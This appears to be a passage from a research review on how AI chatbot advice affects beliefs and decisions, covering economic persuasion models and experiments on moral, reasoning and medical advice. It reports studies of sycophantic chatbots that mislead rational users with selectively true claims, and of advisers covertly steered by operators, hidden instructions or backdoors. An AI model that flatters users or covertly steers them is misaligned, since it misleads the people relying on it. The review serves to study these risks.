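For a bias of 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so she can get at most two. Those two messages cut her expected squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. A bias of 0.01 would allow up to seven messages, and a bias of 0.25 or more leaves only one, which tells her nothing. In a corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel's paper, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

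Advice can be useless even when the adviser's bias is small. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser's words carry no information and the user ignores them. He also shows that advice is useless if the adviser wants the same thing whatever the facts are. A chatbot whose only aim was to sell as much as possible would recommend the largest purchase to everyone, and a user who knew this would learn nothing from it.

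The assumption that the user knows *b* fails when the adviser's aim is hidden. A saver who believes the adviser is unbiased will take his exact figure and invest up to 0.1 too much. Her squared error is then at most 0.01, less than the 0.031 she could expect if she knew about the bias and he could give her only two messages. So a small bias can do less harm when it is hidden than when the user knows about it. But if the hidden bias is 0.5, her expected squared error is 0.167, twice what it would be without advice. A saver who knew the bias could always ignore the adviser, so on average she could not end up worse off than without advice.

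Other models give the user partial knowledge. *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarász, 2008) compares advisers who must disclose their bias with advisers who need not, and finds that in many scenarios both the adviser and the user do better without disclosure. Publishing a chatbot's system prompt therefore may not improve its advice, although this result doesn't justify hiding a large bias from people who suspect nothing. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) considers an adviser who may want the user to act wrongly. Such an adviser can send the messages an honest one would have sent if the facts had been different, and users may disagree about the truth even after infinitely many messages. In this model, the option to check facts doesn't limit the problem, but an adviser's concern for his reputation can.

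### Persuasion with true evidence

An adviser can steer a fully rational user without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly.

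If the prosecutor ordered an investigation that always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in 100. He gets the most convictions by choosing an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is one half, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60 defendants in 100, though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

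On average, the prosecutor's evidence makes the judge neither more nor less accurate. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases. With the evidence she is also right in 70, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones, but she convicts 30 innocent people. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser already knows the truth and can say anything, whereas the prosecutor commits to a test before he knows its result. A chatbot's operator is in a similar position to the prosecutor when he decides in advance which records the chatbot will search.

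This differs from leaving out a known fact, which a rational user can sometimes punish. Sobel explains that if an adviser can prove what he knows, cannot lie, and always wants a higher rating, all his information is revealed. The adviser with the best evidence shows it, the one with the next best then has reason to show his, and the user takes silence as a bad sign. But she has to know which way the adviser is biased and what he could have shown her. The office worker who doesn't know that her employer is steering complaints away from the regulator has no reason to be suspicious when the chatbot doesn't mention regulators.

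*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops the assumption that the persuader is bound by the result. In one example, a central bank announces how it will report on the economy, but with some probability the country's leader secretly replaces the report with whatever message she likes, and the firm that reads it can't tell. Suppose the prosecutor could likewise secretly turn some results into incriminating ones, and the judge knew how often. He would have to make the official investigation more accurate to keep her convinced. He could still get 60 convictions in 100 if he could tamper with no more than three-sevenths of the results (about 43%), but above that rate the judge would never convict. Moderate tampering leaves her no worse off than the original design because she knows the rate and discounts for it, whereas users of a secretly corrupted chatbot usually neither know the rate nor discount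 for it.

### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

A chatbot can also mislead a user without favouring any particular conclusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability while talking to a chatbot that tends to agree with her. They discuss a question with two possible answers, which she initially thinks are equally likely. In each round she voices one of the answers, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then obtains two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports on one of them.

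An impartial response truthfully reports one randomly chosen piece of evidence. A sycophantic response makes the claim, true or false, that most strengthens the view the user has just expressed. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic responses from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% confident of the false answer.

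The first simulated user believes that every response is impartial. Each claim shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 towards the answer it supports, so she reaches 99% confidence in an answer after hearing 12 more claims for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, she almost never became certain of the false answer. She did so significantly more often when 10% of responses were sycophantic, and half the time when all of them were. In that last case the claims had no connection to the truth, and she became certain of whichever answer she had voiced first. A chatbot that made random claims misled her less often than one that agreed with her, so falsehood alone doesn't explain the result.

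Restricting the chatbot to true claims reduced the spirals but didn't eliminate them. When the user voices the false answer, each of the two pieces of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting it, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. When one does, a sycophantic chatbot can use a true claim to support her false belief.

Chandra and colleagues then modelled a user who knows how the chatbot works and tries to infer how sycophantic it is. She fell into spirals much less often. When 10% to 50% of responses were sycophantic, she still did so significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Her rate fell when the share of sycophantic responses reached 60% or more, because such frequent agreement was easy to spot. A chatbot restricted to true claims misled this user more often than one that could invent claims, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

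The risk to the informed user is small, though. If she starts at even odds and her picture of the chatbot is correct, a general result in probability implies that she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase matters when a chatbot has a billion users.

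Chandra and colleagues regard their rational users as an upper limit on how well real people can resist. This is doubtful for the first user, who takes every claim at face value. Real people discount advice, and they can ask a friend or close the chat, whereas the simulated user hears from nobody else for 100 rounds. They also chose plausible settings rather than fitting them to data, so the simulations can't be used to predict how common spirals are. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which a measurably sycophantic chatbot moved choices away from people's initial leanings on average. But participants had a separate conversation for each decision, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when someone returns to the same belief many times.

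### When users' beliefs become training data

The 100 workers who shared a chatbot's mistake might write about what they believed, and a developer might train the next version on their writing. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model this loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. Each person starts with one equally reliable, independent clue about some quantity. In every later round, people replace their estimates with a weighted average of an AI system's output and the estimates of those they listen to. The AI system's output is a weighted average of its previous output and people's current estimates. Everyone eventually converges on one estimate, and Acemoglu and colleagues measure how far it is from the simple average of all the original clues, which is the best estimate anyone could make from them.

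They then divide people into a majority and a minority who listen mostly to their own group. This distorts the consensus even without AI. If the majority makes up two-thirds of the population and links within groups are ten times as likely as links between them, the majority's clues get about 78% of the influence instead of 67%. Training the AI system mostly on the majority makes this worse. For a majority of this size, learning suffers at every level of segregation once the majority supplies more than 80% of the training weight. Favouring the minority can help, but only at intermediate levels of segregation when people rely little on the AI system.

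The main theorem concerns a developer who doesn't know how segregated people are or how much each group relies on the AI system. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any training weights would improve learning in every case within a given range. If the system updates slowly enough, a range of weights does. If it updates too fast, the set of such weights has zero size, because the system keeps feeding people's distorted beliefs back to them. A choice of weights fails this test if it makes learning worse in even one case, so the theorem doesn't show that fast updating harms learning in most cases. The theorem also assumes strong segregation. For example, when the majority is twice the size of the minority, links within groups must always be more than four times as likely as links between them.

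Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI system with two local ones, each trained on the group that has first-hand information about its topic. The local systems improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI, and replacing them with the global system worsens learning on at least one. These results depend partly on the favourable assumptions that each local system learns only from the informed group and that this group relies on it more than the other group does.

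The AI system in this model draws only on what people currently believe. A real chatbot has also learned from textbooks, court records and measurements, and can correct a belief that all its users share. The people in the model never change how much they rely on the AI system, even if it misleads them. The model doesn't include an attacker, but it suggests how one could gain influence. The final consensus is a weighted average of everyone's initial beliefs, so someone who flooded the training data with his own opinions would influence even people who had never used the chatbot, as long as they listened to others who had.

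## Experiments on the quality of AI moral advice and whether people follow it

The harm a faulty adviser does depends on how good its advice usually is and how much weight people give it. Mathematical modellers have to assume both. Experiments can measure the weight fairly well, but they can measure the quality of moral advice only indirectly, because there are no agreed correct answers to compare it with.

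### Ratings of AI moral advice

Researchers most often show people moral advice without telling them who wrote it and ask how good it is. Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations written by people and by OpenAI's GPT-4. The raters considered GPT-4's reasoning more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than the people's.

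Two other teams set a harder test by comparing AI advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* magazine. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes both studies. One team asked university students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online to judge advice by Appiah and by GPT-4 on dilemmas that were new to the model, and found no significant difference in perceived value. In the other study, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Lay raters may miss subtle flaws, but *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study in which academics and clergy with expertise in ethics also valued AI advice as highly as a human expert's.

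OpenAI has replaced these models several times since, so the scores are out of date. Researchers still disagree about whether such scores measure quality at all. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that someone reading quickly might reject an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time, and that it is wrong to assume the average of such casual judgements is more reliable than Appiah's. Christian Terwiesch, who worked on the GPT-4 comparison, concedes that a persuasive writer can convince people that his ethical advice is good. Ratings may also depend on who people think wrote the advice. In *A moral Turing test*, which used the older GPT-3.5, people agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, whether or not a human had. They may also have assumed that a human wrote the justifications they agreed with.

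People who rate the quality of AI moral advice may be grading its verdict. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), GPT-4o argued for both sides of six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. People who read the unselfish advice rated its quality at 79 out of 100 on average, and people who read the selfish advice rated it at 39, although the same model had written both under the same instructions. The selfish advice may have been worse, but even then a high score mainly shows that raters agreed with the recommendation. It doesn't show that the advice improved on what they would have thought without it.

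### Biases and inconsistent answers

Researchers can also test quality by looking for patterns that a sound adviser should not show. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. The researchers found the same omission bias in a second study with 490 people.

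The second study also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people didn't have. Their advice therefore depended on how the user phrased the question. An adviser with this bias would lean towards silence if the office worker asked "Should I report him?" and towards reporting if she asked "Should I keep this to myself?"

The preference for "no" is a more serious bias than the preference for inaction. Many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so a preference for inaction may be a moral view rather than an error. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* adds that mental shortcuts often serve people well, and that deciding which ones to remove from a model is itself an ethical choice. The preference for "no" can't be defended in this way, because rewording the question changes the advice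 even though the case is the same. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 as the models, so newer chatbots may behave differently. A user can check by asking her question both ways.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models could also change their judgement when the researchers merely relabelled the options. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, point out that models judge a dilemma as the user presents it and do not investigate what she has left out. If the office worker doesn't mention that she has seen only two receipts, the model will probably treat her suspicion as fact.

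### Moral reasoning or moral language

Good advice should also rest on the reasons it gives. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues collected more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas from 13 models released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Other language models sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying abstract principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for human adults, half of whom typically reason at the fourth stage. Asking a model to think step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

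Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without developing the reasoning. The stage scores can't establish that, because a philosopher who argued from principle about every case would get the same scores, and two arguments at the same stage may have nothing else in common. The classic dilemmas also have a large literature for models to imitate.

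The models' reasons generally matched their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to appeal to high principles while choosing an option that fitted a lower stage. A reader who finds the principles convincing may assume that the recommendation follows from them, but needs to check separately whether it does.

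### How far advice moves people

In an experiment published in 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested how ChatGPT's advice on the trolley dilemma influenced people. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think*, 1,851 people each read one of six of its answers, three for sacrificing one person to save five and three against, and the researchers analysed 767 valid responses. Some participants knew the advice came from ChatGPT, while others believed it came from a "moral advisor".

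The table shows the results for the footbridge dilemma alongside those of the later experiment with 1,269 people, both reported by Krügel and colleagues. The researchers preregistered the later experiment, meaning that they recorded their plan in advance. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between people who read advice for pushing the man and people who read advice against it.

| Experiment | Reasons given | Adviser named | Judged pushing right after advice for it | Judged pushing right after advice against it | Gap |
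| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | yes | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| 2023 | yes | moral adviser | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| Later | yes | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| Later | yes | moral adviser | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Later | no | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Later | no | moral adviser | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The table has no group that received no advice, but the advice to push the man probably accounts for most of the effect. In the study by Tamura and colleagues, only 27% of participants approved of pushing him before they read a counterargument.

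The gap is smaller for ChatGPT in all three comparisons, so knowing that the adviser is a chatbot may protect people slightly. However, the differences between named advisers in the later experiment were not statistically significant. The gaps may overstate how much advice influences ordinary readers, because the later experiment counted only people who could say afterwards who had advised them and which side the advice took. People who skim advice are probably harder to influence.

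The Decoder reports that 80% of participants in the 2023 experiment believed that the advice would not influence them, but only 67% believed this of other people. Participants can't, on average, be harder to influence than one another, so at least one of these beliefs was wrong.

In the first of three studies, Landes, Francis and Everett used everyday dilemmas, such as one about a promised laptop and another about whether to skip a birthday party for a concert. They gave 189 people in the UK four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o and attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one. Those who had read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who had read unselfish advice.

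Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT, but the label made no significant difference to their answers. This does not show that the two were equally persuasive, because a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that their true effects could differ by around ten points in either direction, a difference nearly as large as the effect itself.

All these participants gave opinions with nothing at stake. *Corrupted by algorithms?* (Leib et al., 2024) tested behaviour with real money. People reported the result of a private die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made them less honest, whether a person or a language model had written it, but advice that encouraged honesty did not make them more honest. The Decoder mentions a 2021 paper on the same subject, *The corruptive force of AI*,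 in which the advice came from GPT-2, a very weak model by later standards. An adviser seems to need little skill to persuade people to do something that earns them money. The experiment doesn't show that it could as easily persuade them to act against their own interests.

### A bad record and bad arguments

In their second study, with 490 people, Landes and colleagues tested whether people stop following an adviser once they have seen it fail. Each participant first judged one of two everyday dilemmas and then put questions to "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to give either very useful advice or advice that merely looked useful. The bad version told one person who asked about lazy teammates that it might help to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the bad version at −33 and the good version at 38 on a scale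 from −50 to 50.

Both versions then displayed the same prepared advice about the first dilemma, and participants judged the dilemma again. Their answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale, and whether AdviceAI had a good or bad record made no significant difference. Unlike the adviser in Sobel's model, AdviceAI didn't need to earn participants' trust before influencing their answers.

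The size of the change is not typical, though, because Landes and colleagues chose two dilemmas on which GPT-4o's advice had clearly changed people's answers in the first study. Selfish advice changed answers by 22 points and unselfish advice by 15. The die-roll experiment showed a similar pattern, but participants here tended to start on the unselfish side, so they had less room to move further in that direction.

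The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its recommendation, which was always the selfish option. One group read ordinary reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. A second group read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma to match the length of the other versions. A third group read absurd reasons, for example that a laptop might become sentient and feel unappreciated if sold for only $200.

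The recommendation alone moved answers about 7 points in the selfish direction. Adding absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way, which Landes and colleagues had not predicted and treat cautiously. Their averages imply that advice with ordinary reasons shifted answers by about 10 points, but they report that it was not significantly more persuasive than advice without reasons. Yet people who read ordinary reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, adopt the recommendation because the adviser made it.

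That rule would stop an adviser that has obviously broken down, but not a corrupted one whose answers look sensible. The absurd arguments in this study were much easier to spot than a false statement about employment law or a missing relevant fact would be, and none of the three studies tested whether people notice these subtler errors.

### Whether people are deferring

Landes and colleagues infer that people were deferring to the advice because adding reasons had no further effect, and Krügel and colleagues infer from a similar finding that people follow advice to escape a dilemma. The finding is less secure than it sounds. In the footbridge experiment, bare advice from ChatGPT produced a larger gap than reasoned advice, so the reasons are unlikely to have helped much. But in the laptop experiment, a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that good reasons could have added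 as much as 7 points, which would double the effect of the bare recommendation.

Even if including reasons with the advice really adds nothing to its effect, people may still be responding to reasons. The bare recommendation about the laptop came with a reminder that the uncle had offered $200 and a website offered $300, and that difference is the main reason for breaking the promise. A participant might have dismissed the extra $100 at first, reconsidered it because AdviceAI recommended selling online, and decided it mattered more than she had thought. The recommendation would only have drawn her attention to the money, which would be why she changed her mind.

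The escape that Krügel and colleagues describe does not require people to believe that the adviser knows better, which fits the ratings their participants gave afterwards on a scale from 0 to 6. Participants thought ChatGPT had less moral authority than the moral adviser (2.28 against 2.91) and found its advice less plausible when it gave no reasons (3.29 against 3.95), but neither opinion had much effect on their judgement of the dilemma. The published version of the paper, *Justification optional*, is more cautious than the first version and suggests only that advice might offer an easy escape.

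Krügel and colleagues also argue that people who follow a chatbot without moral authority justify their choice afterwards by telling themselves that its argument was good. Among participants who followed reasoned advice, those who believed it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible (4.31) than those who believed the same advice came from a moral adviser (3.79).

A simpler explanation is that if people expect little from a chatbot, they will mostly follow its advice when they find it plausible, whereas some may follow a moral adviser even when the argument doesn't convince them. When participants who rejected the advice are included, the difference in plausibility shrinks from about 0.5 to 0.2. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from who followed the advice, and self-deception need not explain much of it.

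If people take advice to escape a hard choice, the advice should influence them more when they find the choice harder. Tamura and colleagues found that, in both trolley dilemmas, people who had rated their first judgement as difficult were more likely to reverse it after reading ChatGPT's counterargument. In the switch dilemma, people who were less confident in their first answer were also more likely to reverse it. Trust in AI and previous use of chatbots did not predict reversals in either dilemma, which counts against the idea that people follow a chatbot because they trust it.

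But ordinary persuasion would produce much the same pattern. An undecided person has less reason to resist a good argument, and someone near the middle of a six-point scale has to move only one point to count as reversing her judgement. The study also had no group that answered twice without reading a counterargument, so some people might have changed their answers anyway.

The same study compared 74 people aged 65 to 83 with 56 aged 19 to 28. On the switch dilemma, 39% of the older group and 23% of the younger group reversed their judgement, compared with 41% and 32% on the footbridge dilemma. The overall difference in reversals was not statistically significant, but the older group moved significantly further along the scale on the switch dilemma. Older people who reversed their judgement on the footbridge dilemma scored lower on nearly all the tests of cognitive function. If this result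 holds up, advice has most influence on some of the people who are least able to check it. Tamura and colleagues did not preregister the study. Only 12% of the older participants had ever used a chatbot, compared with 84% of the younger ones, so older people who now use one every day may respond differently.

The desire to be relieved of a difficult choice can't fully explain these results. Selling a laptop is hardly an agonising decision, but a recommendation without reasons still changed people's answers. Participants given a recommendation with absurd reasons could also have accepted it to avoid choosing, but on average they moved away from it.

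Park and colleagues found that people also care about reasons when they choose an adviser. Their participants were more selective when the adviser had a larger role, choosing none of the advisers 12% of the time when asked which they would consult about a new task, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. People may choose an adviser carefully and still not scrutinise its individual answers. If so, a company that corrupted an adviser after people had chosen it would meet little resistance.

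A better test of deference would give people reasons they were unlikely to think of themselves, and then a second case where those reasons did not apply. People who had adopted the verdict without the reasons would probably repeat it in the second case, as the office worker might when she finds her manager falsifying his expenses. A longer study could repeat the test after weeks of use, since most of the evidence comes from single encounters in a laboratory, according to *Robots in the moral loop*.

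## Experiments on accuracy, decisions and well-being after AI advice

Experiments with the trolley dilemma or the promised laptop measure how much advice changes people's judgements, but not whether it improves them. Other teams have used problems with known answers, decisions about real money, and surveys some weeks after the advice.

### Reasoning problems with right and wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, randomly varied whether an AI adviser was right or wrong and measured the effect on people's accuracy. They used seven problems from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked for the price of the ball, many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

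In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window next to each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right, a gain of 25.2 percentage points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of 14.3 points. These figures include the nearly half of problems on which people never consulted it. When people consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

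Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which is close to deference. The 79.8% probably overstates how often this happened, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then got the same answer from the chatbot would count as having followed it. The experimenters didn't ask for a first answer, so they can't separate these people from those the chatbot misled. The loss of 14.3 points measures the harm better, because it compares people who had the chatbot with people who didn't.

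Anyone who has seen chatbots solve harder puzzles has reason to trust one with a simple question about the price of a ball, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Their experiment therefore shows what can happen when someone secretly corrupts an adviser that users have good reason to trust. The users didn't seem to notice the corruption. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% among people working alone, and it did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers.

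The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per problem. On a single problem without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of problems when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. They chose to consult it that often, so they may have differed in other ways from people who rarely did.

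In the third experiment, 450 people again had the chatbot for all but one problem. About half of them earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which made them more careful.

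The table gives the percentage of problems solved in the first and third experiments. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how often the chatbot would have to be wrong for its harm to cancel out its benefit.

| Group | Without chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Gain (points) | Loss (points) | Break-even error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 25.2 | 14.3 | 64% |
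| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 26.1 | 11.7 | 69% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 16.8 | 18.7 | 47% |

In the first experiment, a chatbot that was wrong about half the time raised average accuracy from about 46% to 51%. The problems are designed to mislead people, so wrong advice often replaced an answer that would have been wrong anyway. With pay and feedback, people did much better by themselves, and the same chatbot did not improve their accuracy (63.3% with it, 64.2% without). They resisted wrong advice more often than the others did, yet it seems to have lowered their accuracy more (by 19 points rather than 12), because they would have got more answers right without it. That difference could be due to chance, though, since each person in the third experiment solved only one problem without the chatbot.

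These break-even rates don't apply to other kinds of question. In the model of the office worker's numerical estimates, the rate was only about 7.8%. People would also probably stop consulting a chatbot if they noticed it was wrong half the time.

### Medical scenarios

Most people who want advice have to decide what to mention and then interpret a long reply, unlike someone asking about a bat-and-ball puzzle, which fits into one message and has a single number as its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this kind of advice-seeking with 1,298 people in the UK.

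For an experiment by Bean and colleagues, three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person who falls ill at home. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that someone should consider in each case. Participants read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

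The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions. The table compares these results with how often the model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to the user | Right course of action, model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
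| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did significantly better at naming conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half. The control group and the chatbot users did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action.

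The exchange broke down at two points, the first of which was the user's description. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. This helps explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition so much less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario.

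The second problem was that users chose poorly among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations but in at most about a third of final answers.

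The chatbot also gave inconsistent advice. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Some users handled the chatbot well. One held back a piece of information and later used it to check the conditions the chatbot had suggested.

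The 94.9% figure for the models alone exaggerates the communication problem when it comes to the practical decision. The models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average, so a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would still often have gone wrong. The models also worked from a tidy written scenario, which no real patient has. Because the control group could search the web, the trial doesn't compare chatbot advice with no help at all.

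Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since released far stronger models. A newer chatbot that asked better questions might recover much of what users leave out. But the researchers found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted well how people would do with a model. When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores across scenarios had no relationship to those of real people. Better results from newer models in tests without people therefore don't show that the public would do better with them.

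### Why people can do worse than their adviser

Researchers had seen a gap between a model alone and a person using it before chatbots became popular. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. On tasks where people chose between fixed options, this second gap was 0.27.

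The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46. When the AI did, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

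Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they didn't test this directly. If they are right, people are worst at noticing a corrupted adviser on the questions where they have most reason to consult one.

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn how good the AI was. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the analysis and found that only ten had a condition where participants learned the correct answers as they went along. The typical study was a single session with 30 tasks and no practice. Compared with the better of person and AI alone, combinations scored 0.12 higher with this feedback and 0.17 lower without it, though neither figure clearly differed from zero.

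The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. Combinations were ahead by 0.30 when people received both explanations and feedback, and behind by 0.31 when they received explanations alone. Explanations may therefore help only people who can find out whether the AI's answers were correct. The 0.30 figure rests on only 24 results, and its range of uncertainty includes zero. Berger and colleagues also stress that they compared different studies. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not.

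Shaw and Nave randomised feedback and pay together, which made people better at rejecting wrong answers, but people using the chatbot still did no better than people alone. One reason may be that the chatbot was wrong at random, so its record gave no clue about which answers to doubt, and people could catch a mistake only by solving the problem themselves. Users would face the same difficulty with a backdoor that appeared on a few unrelated questions.

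On average, AI advice has made people more accurate than they were alone, even in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with a sycophantic chatbot. The medical trial is an exception, perhaps because its control group could use good websites. On moral questions, people rarely get the kind of feedback that Berger and colleagues think would help.

### A donation after a live conversation

Researchers can measure whether advice changes what people do with real money even when a decision has no correct answer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with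 another participant acting as adviser, and some decided without a discussion. After exclusions, the study had 572 people, including the human advisers.

The average donation was £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that advice had no effect. Maier and colleagues therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data.

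| Comparison | Difference in average donation | How many times better "no effect" predicts the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI advice and no advice | £4.6 | 2.37 |
| AI advice and human advice | £2.5 | 5.21 |
| Human advice and no advice | £2.1 | 5.92 |

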